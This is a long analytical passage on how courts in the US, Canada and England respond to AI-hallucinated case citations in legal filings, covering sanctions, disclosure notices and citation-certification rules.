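The Ninth Circuit disciplined the lawyers for signing and filing, not for using AI. It wrote that it generally does not matter whether a false citation comes from a program or a person. The source mattered only in deciding whether the lawyers had been honest about it.

The Ninth Circuit also said that a signer must, at a minimum, check that the cases and quotations are real and that the cases deal with roughly the right subject. A competent lawyer "must also read and reason", which means reading each cited authority and judging whether it supports the argument.

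*Singh v. Gonzales*, one of the real decisions in the reply brief, is a Ninth Circuit immigration case. The brief cited it to show that small translation errors should not make an asylum seeker's testimony unbelievable, but *Singh* concerned a late request to reopen a case. The citation would pass an existence check, and a lawyer would have to read the decision to discover that it does not help.

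The judges thought such errors might eventually be more dangerous than invented cases because lawyers and judges are more likely to miss them. They also rejected the defence that other, uncited cases supported the same points, since the lawyer has to find and cite any such cases.

The standard is hard to enforce in less obvious cases. The court acknowledged that some inaccuracies may be hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning, and it punished only misrepresentations that were obvious to anyone who read the cited decision. The sworn statement it required is also narrower than the standard, because it certifies that the authorities exist but not that the signer has read them or that they support the argument.

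### How conduct after discovery changes the penalty

The Ninth Circuit said it might have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief. It said the penalty, including the suspension, was severe because of their repeated lack of candour.

In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) looked for the same pattern across many courts by reviewing 100 of the most recent resolved US matters involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. A stricter sample included only matters with a meaningful connection to AI, a final outcome and enough information to assess the lawyer's response. Nearly every incident with a highly material error led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted the blame, repeated the misconduct or introduced new errors after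 receiving notice, and much less common when they promptly admitted the error.

This is an association, so a lawyer can't use it to predict how much leniency a confession will bring. The database consists of court decisions, in which the judge who describes the lawyer's behaviour is usually the one who sets the penalty. A judge who has decided to be severe has reason to dwell on evasions. A lawyer with many false citations may also be more tempted to hide them than a lawyer with one. But the database omits briefs that lawyers withdraw in time, so Feldman's sample may understate the benefit of owning up early.

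*Withers* is a partial exception. Aycock acknowledged that both out-of-state lawyers had been open about the source of their errors, yet barred them for two years, four times as long as the Ninth Circuit's suspension. But a longer ban doesn't necessarily do more harm to a lawyer's practice. The city's lawyer said *Withers* was the only Mississippi case she had ever worked on, so two years without access to that court may affect her little. The lawyers in *Lnu* work at a California firm that mainly handles immigration cases, and such a firm would normally take its appeals to the Ninth Circuit.

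Courts also penalize similar filings differently. In another immigration case, a Seventh Circuit panel saw "tell-tale signs of AI hallucinations" in a brief but only admonished the lawyer, according to Law360's *Attorney Escapes With Admonishment After 7th Circuit Fake Citations* (2026).

### Lawyers who offend again

Some lawyers repeat the error while trying to correct it. In a Nevada lawsuit against several brothels, the plaintiff's lawyers included a local lawyer who admitted using AI and lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. When the other side pointed out false citations in their motion, they called the complaints a distraction and filed a reply with misquotations. The other side reported those too, and about a month later the plaintiff's lawyers filed an amended motion that still cited a non-existent case.

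The headline of Masnick's Techdirt article *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) describes the corrected brief as having "more" fake cases, but the passages quoted from Judge Andrew Gordon's order are less clear. Gordon found one non-existent case and one unsupported citation in the amended motion and wrote that the errors "remain uncorrected", so they may have been left over from the first version.

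Both citations supported a central argument, that under Nevada law a contract signed under threat is automatically void. The plaintiff's new local lawyer later conceded that he could find no Nevada law supporting this. Gordon quoted *Lnu*, then only weeks old, when he rejected the claim that the argument could stand without the two cases. He struck the filings and ordered the campaign group and the first local lawyer's firm to pay the other side's legal fees.

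In the New York appeal *LeTennier*, a lawyer filed papers containing 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. He told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate, and it fined him $5,000 for the false ones. According to the legal software company Relativity, the judge in the Florida case *ByoPlanet* found that a lawyer had "repeatedly regurgitated" invented cases across several matters after receiving notice.

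The five repeat offenders in Pfefferkorn's sample all worked alone or in small firms. Four appeared in two cases each. The fifth, a family lawyer with four cases in 30 days, had reportedly begun to close his practice and give up his licence. One of the five was the lawyer in *Gardner v. Combs*, whom the judge fined $6,000 in December 2025 and ordered to report himself to disciplinary authorities. *Combs Accuser's Atty Sanctioned For AI-Hallucinated Citation* (Baranauckas, 2025) reports that the lawyer had ignored repeated warnings to verify his filings. Pfefferkorn may have already counted this case as one of the lawyer's two.

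The five lawyers account for about twelve of the 114 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample, and seven of those twelve were repeats. If courts had stopped each lawyer completely after the first case, they would have prevented only about seven of the 114 cases. The true number of repeats is probably higher, since some false citations go unnoticed and the sample ends in October 2025. But most of the cases came from lawyers with no earlier case in the sample, and suspending repeat offenders could have affected them only by deterring them.

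There is little evidence of deterrence. Alabama lawyers had particular reason to know about *Johnson*, but false citations have continued to appear in the state's courts. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a later case in which the judge ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. But one later case does not prove that *Johnson* deterred nobody.

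### How far a ban reaches and what it costs the client

The effect of a ban on a lawyer depends on who imposes it. Judges decide who may appear in their own courts, but state authorities control the licence to practise. A judge can refer a lawyer to those authorities, as judges in England also do, but cannot decide the outcome.

| Measure | Where it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualification | One case | Three lawyers in *Johnson* |
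| Bar or suspension by a court | That court | Two years in *Withers*, six months in *Lnu* |
| Suspension of a licence | Legal practice throughout the state | One year in California, stayed after 30 days |

The California suspension followed a motion with citation errors. The lawyer denied that AI had caused them. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that the State Bar also filed charges against two other lawyers. The suspension was stayed after 30 days, so the lawyer could return to work sooner than the lawyers in *Lnu* could return to the Ninth Circuit. But a lawyer whose licence is suspended cannot simply move to another court in the state.

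Some judges have required lawyers to report their own misconduct to other judges. The orders in *Johnson* and *Lnu* both required lawyers to notify the judges in their other pending cases. A tracker from the law firm Ropes & Gray lists another Alabama order that requires a lawyer to file a copy of the order in every case he joins for the next 12 months. Notification lets other judges check a lawyer's work more closely, but it does not stop him from filing.

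All these measures also burden clients. In *Johnson* the burden was small because the attorney general had other lawyers ready to take over, and Manasco paused the case for only 30 days. In *Withers*, Aycock cancelled the trial planned for March 2026 and gave both sides 60 days to find new lawyers. She accepted that this could cause hardship but thought the misconduct was too serious for that to matter. She would dismiss the plaintiff's case if he neither found a lawyer nor chose to represent himself. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* lists him as representing himself. This was possible partly because he is a lawyer, and most clients would find it much harder.

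Some clients lose their cases because of their lawyers' false citations. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York entered judgment against a company in a trademark dispute because its lawyer had filed false citations three times. Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) reports that he kept answering requests for corrections with documents that contained more false citations. The judge wrote that the lawyer "apparently cannot" learn from his mistakes, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*. Two months later, the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed a family's appeal in a trust dispute because their lawyer had cited invented cases, Fortune (2026) reported. The lawyer can still file in that court if another lawyer also signs.

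## The Federal Court of Canada's rule that AI use be declared

On 20 December 2023, the Federal Court of Canada published a notice telling anyone who used AI to write part of a court document to say so at the top of that document. The notice was meant to alert the court before a false citation reached a judge, whereas fines and suspensions come afterward. It requires filers to disclose AI use but not to vouch for their citations, and almost nobody has complied.

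The Federal Court hears cases involving the federal government from across Canada, most of them about immigration. Courts in Manitoba and Yukon had already introduced disclosure rules in June 2023. The Canadian Bar Association wanted wider and longer consultation before the Federal Court adopted its own. The chief justice's office replied that the notice reflected two years of work by the court's technology committee, according to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure, won't use automated decision-making tools*.

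### What filers must declare

In the first version of its notice, the court suggested a general declaration that AI "was used to generate content in this document", according to Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024). The court revised the notice on 7 May 2024, mainly to clarify when filers had to make the declaration. The new sample declaration lists the paragraphs that AI helped to write.

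The Federal Court's revised notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires lawyers, self-represented litigants and interveners (outsiders whom the court allows to take part in a case) to declare their use of AI. The declaration must appear in the first paragraph of any document that they prepared for the litigation and that contains content "created or generated directly by AI". The notice exempts expert reports because the court expects experts to disclose AI use when they describe their methods.

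Filers must declare AI use when the AI's role resembles that of a co-author. They need not declare AI that only suggested changes to their own text, if they considered the changes and made them by hand. They also need not declare software that cannot generate new content, such as voice recognition. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes a video in which Justice Alan Diner, who chairs the technology committee, gave more examples.

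| Use of AI | Must the filer declare it? |
|---|---|
| Pasting a chatbot's text into an argument | Yes |
| Asking a chatbot for the leading cases, then confirming that they exist | Yes |
| Pasting in parts of a chatbot's assessment of the other side's argument | Yes |
| Translating a decision into English or French | Yes |
| Checking grammar and spelling | No |

The second example is not obvious from the notice. A lawyer who gets three case names from a chatbot, then reads the cases and writes about them in his own words, might reasonably think that AI generated none of the document. Diner answers that AI still found the content. Sookman had objected in 2023, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, that there was no convincing reason to require a declaration once a person had properly verified the material.

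In the revised notice, the court also promises that a declaration "in and of itself, will not attract an adverse inference", meaning that a judge will not think less of a document merely because AI helped to write it. The person who signs the document remains responsible for its accuracy, and the court urges filers to verify anything AI produces.

### How many filers complied

By November 2024 the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. It expected 24,000 cases that year. "We know that more than two have used artificial intelligence," Diner said in the English video. The court posted it on YouTube on 1 November, along with a French video by another judge. Three days later the English video had just over 400 views.

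Chief Justice Paul Crampton later said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had declared AI use, according to National Magazine's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*. That is at most one in 7,000. The latest published count, in the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), was "only 4–5 at last check" at the end of May 2025. In October 2025, Crampton still described the number as very low but gave no figure.

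Nobody has measured how many filers used AI, so it is unclear how bad this is. According to the same minutes, more than half of those present at a recent immigration meeting had said they used it. But a representative of the immigration lawyers had told the court at an earlier meeting that such answers mostly concerned work other than court filings, such as letters supporting visa applications (the Canadian Bar Association's *Meeting of Federal Court with CBA*).

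Her explanation could account for part of the gap, but not most of it. If AI had written something in only 1% of the 28,000 filings, 280 would have needed a declaration, and at most four had one. Everyone could have complied only if AI had written something in at most one filing in 7,000.

### Why filers stay silent

Crampton suggested that filers either were not using AI, did not know about the notice or were deliberately ignoring it. Ignorance of the notice is plausible, especially among self-represented litigants, who have no professional body to send them updates. Some who knew about it were unsure what it covered. In May 2025, a year after the revision, the representative of the intellectual property lawyers was still asking the court when they had to declare AI use.

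Filers may also fear suspicion. The court's promise covers only the judge's reaction, and the declaration is meant to make the other side more suspicious. Crampton said he wanted opponents to know about AI use so that they "could maybe pay more attention" to citations and evidence (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). A lawyer who declares AI use invites closer scrutiny from an opponent, and perhaps questions from a client about the bill. How much this matters is unclear, because the court has only guessed at filers' reasons.

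People who use AI carefully but don't declare it are also unlikely to be caught, because accurate work gives the court no reason to ask whether they used AI. In the court's best-known cases of undeclared use, false citations exposed it. The penalties therefore fall mainly on people who had already breached their duty not to mislead the court, and rarely on the much larger group who filed accurate work without the required declaration.

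### The $100 order and heavier penalties

The first lawyer to pay personally for undeclared AI use represented a family in an immigration case, *Hussein*. He had asked for more time and permission to add evidence, and the court could not find some of the cases he cited. The court issued four directions before he admitted relying on Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration lawyers, without checking the results.

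According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025), the AI tool invented two cases. It also made up the legal test for admitting new evidence and cited an irrelevant case to support it. Checking whether the cited cases existed would have caught the two invented ones but not the false test. The lawyer called the invented cases "mis-cited", which Associate Judge Catharine Moore considered an attempt to mislead the court.

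In June 2025 Moore ordered him to pay C$100 to the government. In the Federal Court's *Hussein v. The Minister of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship* (2025), she wrote that the "real issue" was not his use of AI but "the failure to declare that use". She kept the sum low because he had apologised and had not charged the family. She also blamed the government's lawyers, who had not mentioned the invented cases or responded to any of the four directions, and she did not want the government to profit from their silence.

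Moore's view of the real issue is debatable, because the court would have had the same false law in front of it if the lawyer had declared his use of Visto.ai and still cited two invented cases. In *Arora*, a later case, a self-represented litigant cited two non-existent cases, and another associate judge inferred that he had used AI. Unlike Moore, she said the failure to verify the material was even more important than the missing declaration, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Arora v. Canadian National Railway*. She ordered the litigant to declare and verify any AI use in his next filing. He also had to pay C$1,000 in costs because he had lost the motion.

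A self-represented litigant in another case cited a nonexistent decision again after being told about the notice. In 2024 a federal labour board found that he had cited more than 30 decisions, only two of them accurately, and that AI had generated the rest. The board also told him about the Federal Court's notice. In March 2025 he filed papers in the Federal Court that cited "Fontaine v Canada, 2004 FC 1777", which does not exist. He denied that AI had invented the case but admitted using AI for drafting and preliminary research. He made no declaration, even after the court ordered him to address the notice. In *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi* (2025), the judge removed the papers from the file and ordered him to pay C$500.

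Under the court's practice guidelines of 20 June 2025, anyone who fails to declare AI use may have to pay costs or explain why they are not in contempt, as the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Canadian Guidelines Regarding Trial Lawyers Use of AI* (2026) note. In October, shortly before he retired, Crampton called the C$100 order "a signal". He said the court would not hesitate to impose larger sums or start contempt proceedings, because it could not have people "thumbing their noses at our practice directions".

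In March 2026, the court made a heavier order when it dismissed a motion by a national Indigenous fisheries organisation that had relied on invented case law. It required the organisation and its in-house lawyer to pay solicitor-client costs (Singh, 2026, *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*). These costs cover most or all of the other side's legal bill, whereas a losing party in Canada usually pays only part of it.

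In June 2026, in a disciplinary case outside the Federal Court, a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, the province's regulator of lawyers, over AI-fabricated citations. An expert told Law Times (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026) that no Canadian court or tribunal had ordered more for such citations. The sum is over 300 times that in *Hussein*, although the costs of a disciplinary case are not directly comparable with a penalty for one motion.

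### What a declaration could achieve

If a declaration names paragraphs 20 to 30, the judge's clerks and the other side know where to start checking. Diner hoped that opposing lawyers would do most of the checking. *Hussein* shows the weakness of that plan, since the government's lawyers stayed silent even when the court was asking about the cases. A declaration might have prompted them to look sooner, but they would still have had to look up each case.

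The declaration would also become less useful as more people complied. If half of the 28,000 filings in 2024 had carried one, the court would have had 14,000 to examine, at a time when its workload had grown far faster than its staff. Readers might check documents without a declaration less carefully, although these would still contain human errors and undeclared AI use.

Macintosh Zheng (2026) objects in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* that disclosure shows that someone used AI but not whether the citations are real. He is developing a citation checker and so has an interest in the argument, but he is right that the court requires disclosure and only urges verification.

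The Canadian figures show that filers overwhelmingly ignored the duty to declare AI use, but not how many fabricated citations the court would have received without the notice. A lawyer who checked every case because of the notice, but left out the declaration, did the most important thing the court wanted. So did a litigant who stopped using AI because of it. Both would be counted the same way as someone who had never heard of the notice.

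National figures also do not show whether the notice reduced fabricated citations. Canadian courts and tribunals flagged invented cases in seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to 13 April, according to National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026). The article concludes that no institutional response has "slowed the curve". But the decisions come from 45 bodies with different rules and, as in Oregon, AI use was growing at the same time. A better test would compare random samples of filings from before and after the notice, or from the Federal Court and a similar court without such a rule.

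### Standing orders in the United States

American judges began requiring similar statements seven months before the Canadian notice. They used standing orders, which set a judge's own rules for cases in their courtroom. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first on 30 May 2023, three days after *The New York Times* reported on *Mata*. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) quotes his order and three that followed within ten days.

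| Judge | Who must make a statement | What they must state |
|---|---|---|
| Starr | Everyone who appears in a case | Either AI will not draft any part of a filing, or a person will check what it drafts against print volumes or traditional legal databases |
| Baylson | Anyone who used any kind of AI to prepare a filing | That they used AI, and that they verified every citation |
| Fuentes | Anyone who used generative AI for research or drafting | Which tool they used and how |
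| Vaden | Anyone whose filing contains text drafted with generative AI | Which program drafted which parts, and that no confidential business information reached unauthorised parties |

Starr's order makes noncompliance easier to detect than the Canadian notice does, because everyone must file the certificate. If a party's certificate is missing, the court knows that party has not complied, and Starr strikes its filings. In Canada only AI users must make a declaration, so a document without one may come from someone who used no AI or someone who ignored the rule. The sworn statements in *Lnu* also avoid this ambiguity, because the firm's lawyers must include one in every filing. A lawyer can still file a false certificate, but that requires lying rather than just staying silent.

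His order also partly bans AI, since it forbids unchecked AI drafting unless a party persuades him that a program is reliable enough. Judge Michael Newman in the Southern District of Ohio went further and banned the use of AI to prepare any filing, though he exempted legal and internet search engines. A ban is even harder to enforce than a disclosure rule, because even careful users would be admitting a violation if they disclosed that they had used AI.

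### Whether judges should require disclosure

Grossman and Brown are computer scientists, and Grimm is a retired federal judge. In *Judicature*, a journal for judges, they argued that standing orders on AI use were unnecessary because Rule 11 already requires signers to make a reasonable inquiry. They thought a standing order was unlikely to add much if Rule 11's penalties did not deter a lawyer.

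They also thought the orders could do harm. Some were so vague that a lawyer could not tell whether to report the writing assistant Grammarly or the AI features of a legal database. Requirements differed from one judge to the next, and a lawyer who missed one could face sanctions. Lawyers might have to reveal their legal strategy to explain how they used AI, and the extra burden could discourage people from using tools that make litigation cheaper. The three authors preferred public warnings or, if a court felt it needed a rule, a court-wide one adopted after public comment.

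The Canadian notice addresses several of these objections. It applies to the whole court, followed consultation, defines AI and requires filers to identify only the paragraphs that AI helped to write. Compliance was still close to zero, so inconsistency between judges cannot be the main reason filers do not declare AI use. The complaint about vagueness has more support, because lawyers were still asking what the notice covered a year after the court revised it.

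Grossman, Grimm and Brown made an exception for self-represented litigants and saw no problem with requiring them to disclose help from AI. They compared this to existing rules that require disclosure when a lawyer secretly helps write such a litigant's papers. The Federal Court rejected that approach as unfair because it would place extra AI duties only on people without lawyers.

Supporters of disclosure orders can reply that the orders educate filers. Several of the lawyers whom courts fined had said they did not know the risk, and Rule 11 does not mention AI. Starr's certificate warns every lawyer at the start of a case, before they write a brief. This is a good argument for a form that everyone must sign, but a weaker one for a notice on a court's website, which the people who most need the warning may never see. The lawyer in *Hussein* did not mention the Canadian notice even when explaining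 himself to the judge.

Some American courts have decided against disclosure rules. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy on AI advises judges not to require disclosure in pleadings. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the Alexandria division of a federal district court in Virginia has no plans for AI-specific orders. Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that lawyers there who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions.

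## Florida's and the Tenth Circuit's rules that citations be certified

Florida's courts can no longer require filers to disclose their use of AI. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a document filed in a Florida state court certifies that its citations are real, regardless of what tool produced them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, has adopted a rule on checking citations that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is easier to test whether a citation is accurate than whether a filer used AI. Anyone with a good legal database can look up a cited case, but the Federal Court of Canada received almost no declarations of AI use and could not tell who should have made one.

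### What a signature means in Florida

Several of Florida's local circuits had ordered filers to disclose their use of AI and to certify that their documents were accurate. The state's Supreme Court considered these orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" of different duties they created. It replaced them by amending Rule 2.515, which sets out what a signature on a court document means.

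The Florida Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule 2.515* (2026) requires lawyers and self-represented litigants who sign a court document to represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Signers already represented that they had read the document, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that they were not filing it to cause delay. If the new representation is false, a judge can impose sanctions with or without a request from the other side, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond. Sanctions can include a reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal of the case, costs and legal fees.

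The new clause is stricter than the older one about good grounds because it omits the words "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". A lawyer who honestly believed that a chatbot's invented case was real has still made a false representation. A sound argument, the defence that the city's lawyer tried in *Withers*, might show good grounds, but the new clause requires the cited cases to exist. Read literally, the clause also covers a mistyped volume number, so judges will have to decide when to punish.

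The clause is less clear about real cases that do not support the argument. A Florida judge might treat citations to these cases as inaccurate, or rely on the older requirement of good grounds.

In a separate order on the same day, the court barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements by any means. Those courts can still warn people about AI and about sanctions for inaccurate filings.

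### What the Tenth Circuit will require

The Tenth Circuit hears federal appeals from Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming. It opened its draft rules for public comment on 18 September 2026 and published the final version on 20 November, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules* page. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026) that the court received only a few comments. No other federal appeals court has adopted a similar rule.

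Lawyers and self-represented litigants will have to confirm that a person has checked that every cited authority exists, that the quotations and references are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. Florida's wording does not clearly require the last check, which is close to the standard the Ninth Circuit described in *Lnu*.

Press accounts leave some doubt about whether the rule covers all filings or only those that use AI. Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) first describes mandatory human review of filings that use AI, then a duty to certify "all cited authorities and quotations", without limiting that duty to such filings. *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи, створені за допомогою ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes the September draft as applying to documents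 prepared with AI.

If only AI users have to certify their citations, a missing certificate could mean either that the filer didn't use AI or that they used it and didn't certify. A missing declaration in Canada is ambiguous in the same way. A false citation would still give the court a reason to investigate.

One federal trial judge in Colorado avoids part of this problem. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires every filing to state whether anyone used generative AI, and everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. But only those who used AI must certify that the cited cases are real. A lawyer who copied a false citation from an old brief could truthfully report no AI use and would not have to certify that the case exists.

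The Tenth Circuit's penalties can fall on the lawyer, the client or both:

| Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|
| Waiver of the issue | The party loses the affected argument but can pursue the rest of the appeal |
| Striking the document | The court ignores the filing |
| Dismissal or affirmance | The appeal fails and the lower court's decision stands |
| Money | The offender pays a penalty or the other side's costs, including legal fees |
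| Discipline | The lawyer may receive a reprimand, a suspension or a permanent bar from the court |

Waiver can be more proportionate than dismissal. If one of four arguments in a brief depends on an invented case, the client can lose that argument and keep the other three. But the client still suffers for the lawyer's mistake, and if the lost argument was the only good one, waiver has much the same result as dismissal.

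The court had already imposed some of these penalties without the rule. In December 2025, the Tenth Circuit (2025) rejected the appeal in *Moore v. City of Del City* on its merits and, as an alternative ground, dismissed it as a sanction for misusing generative AI. It also ordered a lawyer to pay $1,000 for citing seven non-existent cases (Colorado Politics, 2026). The lawyer had asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support an argument and received what she called a "10th Circuit sounding case name". In March 2026 the Tenth Circuit (2026) warned another appellant about apparent AI misuse in a reply brief and several motions.

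The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings, according to InternetUA. He said the court proposed the rule because it kept receiving AI-generated material that nobody had checked properly.

### Earlier attempts in the Fifth Circuit and Ontario

The Fifth Circuit considered a similar measure in 2023. EDRM's *Judicial Orders*, a list of court rules on AI, identifies it as an amendment to the circuit's Rule 32.3. The amendment would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to write a document or that a person had checked the AI's output for accuracy. Lawyers who had not used AI would not have had to certify anything new about their citations.

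Some lawyers called the proposal unnecessary and others thought it too weak, according to article summaries in Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The court dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. Several law scholars agreed and hoped other courts would follow. Judge Fuentes, one of the first judges to require disclosure, also withdrew his order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

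The Fifth Circuit has since dealt with false citations under its existing powers. *Withers* shows that filings within the circuit continued to cite invented cases, but it doesn't show whether the abandoned rule would have prevented this.

Since 2024, Ontario's civil procedure rules have required a lawyer to certify that every authority listed in a factum, the written argument a party files before a hearing, is authentic. The requirement applies whether or not anyone used AI.

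The rule was in force when Ontario's Superior Court heard *Ko v. Li* in 2025. A lawyer had cited non-existent, AI-generated cases in her factum and relied on them in oral argument. The University of Alberta's *Selected Canadian Legal Decisions and Directives Regarding Generative AI* (2025) reproduces passages in which Justice Myers wrote that lawyers must read cases before citing them. At the "barest minimum", Myers wrote, they must not cite cases that do not exist or that "stand for the opposite" of what the lawyer argues.

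The certification requirement therefore did not keep invented cases out of that hearing. It is much harder to know how often it has worked, because a lawyer who discovers a false case while preparing to sign will delete it. Myers's minimum is also stricter than the certificate, because a real case can still decide the point the other way.

### Connecticut, Pennsylvania, Texas and California

Other American courts are moving towards requiring verification, although many of their rules still apply only to AI output. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports a statewide requirement that also covers evidence. *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (Couloumbis, 2026) reports that a committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was considering a rule in November. The measures below for Texas and for Santa Clara County in California are local.

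| State | Measure | Who is covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Filers must independently verify AI-generated citations and evidence or risk losing the case | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Adopted |
| Pennsylvania | A verification rule to keep fabricated or misleading information out of filings | Not settled | Under consideration |
| Texas | Filers must review and verify AI output | All litigants in the federal Eastern District | Amendment planned for December 2025 |
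| California | Filing a document certifies that it is accurate | Anyone who files in Santa Clara County's court | Local rule; the State Bar has proposed a duty for lawyers statewide |

The Texas amendment gives some indication of how well an earlier rule worked. The Eastern District's first version, introduced in December 2023, applied only to self-represented litigants. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* quotes the court's explanation that it had since seen "an increasing number" of filings with unchecked AI content. The rule clearly did not solve the problem, but it did not cover lawyers, and the court did not say how many of the bad filings came from them.

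### Whether certification adds anything to Rule 11

The main objection to certification is that lawyers already certify much the same thing under Rule 11 when they sign a filing. A lawyer who signs without checking the citations may well sign the certification without checking them either.

In a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, a local lawyer received two briefs from colleagues in Texas on the day they were due. He read both in full but checked none of the citations, because nothing looked wrong and he trusted the people who wrote them. He might have signed a certificate for the same reasons. In another case, described in the National Law Review, lawyers told the court that they had prepared "a thoroughly cite-checked final document". The judge found false citations in it and noted that the lawyers had filed similar ones in another case at about the same time.

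However, Rule 11 applies only to federal trial courts, so it does not govern appeals or cases in Florida's state courts. It also excludes disputes over the exchange of evidence, such as the one in *Johnson*. The Tenth Circuit's new rule also forbids filing a document to cause delay or increase costs, and requires factual claims to have support in the record. These provisions closely resemble parts of Rule 11, so the court is partly extending to appeals a duty already enforced by trial courts.

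Courts can sometimes fill such gaps without a new rule. Spencer Fane's *Can't Say They Didn't Warn You* describes how Colorado's state appeals court dealt with invented cases. The court started from an ordinary rule that an opening brief must cite the authorities the appellant relies on, then explained when it might impose sanctions.

Florida's wording makes fault easier to establish. In *Mata*, Judge Castel had to find subjective bad faith because the other side had not asked for sanctions. A Florida judge acting without such a request needs to find only that a cited authority does not exist or that the citation is inaccurate, and does not have to decide what the lawyer knew or how much checking would have been reasonable.

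Florida's rule could be harsh on someone who checked their citations honestly. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a professional research service supplied the non-existent case. The lawyer would still have breached Florida's rule, although a judge could decide not to punish them. The rule could be even harsher on self-represented litigants who lack access to a full legal database.

Supporters can also argue that a specific rule gives these litigants better notice. Rule 11 already applies to them. In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*, a case listed by Ropes & Gray, a federal court in Colorado found that self-represented plaintiffs had violated it by filing "fabricated legal authority", despite their claim of good faith. But Rule 11 does not mention AI or invented cases. A requirement that cited cases exist is much easier to understand than one that arguments be "warranted by existing law".

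The certification language helps only if people see it before they file. Florida does not require a separate certificate, because the signer certifies the citations by filing the document. A self-represented litigant can therefore certify every citation without having heard of Rule 2.515. Santa Clara County's rule works the same way.

A separate certificate, such as Ontario's, could also prompt a lawyer to ask whether anyone has looked up the cases. Florida's rule does not include one, and the state's ban on local certification requirements prevents trial judges from adding one. Because of the ban, lawyers no longer have to learn a different form for each circuit, but a single statewide form would have provided the same uniformity and shown every signer the promise. A rule could demand more than a signature by requiring filers to attach copies of the cases they cite.

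### The missing before-and-after figures

Neither Florida nor Ontario appears to have published figures that compare false citations before and after its rule. For Florida, the best baseline is in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026), which found 54 Florida cases in Charlotin's database at the beginning of June. That total includes federal cases, such as *Arch Insurance v. A3 Development*, which the state rule does not cover. Later counts will also include documents filed before 15 June, because a court may take months to rule on a false citation.

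A fall in Florida cases would not by itself show that the rule worked. Henderson reports that Charlotin says cases have decreased worldwide in 2026 because of greater awareness and better models. Florida's federal courts would make a useful comparison, since many of the same lawyers practice there but the state rule does not apply. The comparison might understate the rule's effect, because a lawyer who starts checking citations for state court will probably check them for federal court too.

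For Ontario, the published Canadian totals combine courts and tribunals across the country, so they cannot isolate the effect of the certificate.

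## Ayinde v Haringey and the duties of law firms in England

Certification rules put the duty on the person who signs a document. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), High Court judges in London also told managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers (the offices that barristers share) to take practical steps against the misuse of AI. They warned that courts would ask whether those leaders had done so.

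The judgment deals with two unrelated cases, *Ayinde v Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. Both reached the court under its Hamid jurisdiction, which is its inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce the duties that lawyers owe it. The name comes from a 2012 immigration case. The court calls the lawyers to a hearing to explain themselves, then decides whether to refer them to a regulator or take stronger action. The Bar Standards Board regulates barristers, who specialise in legal argument and court hearings. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors, who manage a client's case and often hire a barrister for it.

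### Five invented cases in a housing claim

Frederick Ayinde sued the London Borough of Haringey for not housing him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His solicitors were Haringey Law Centre, a small charity. A pupil barrister, who was still completing her training, wrote the legal grounds.

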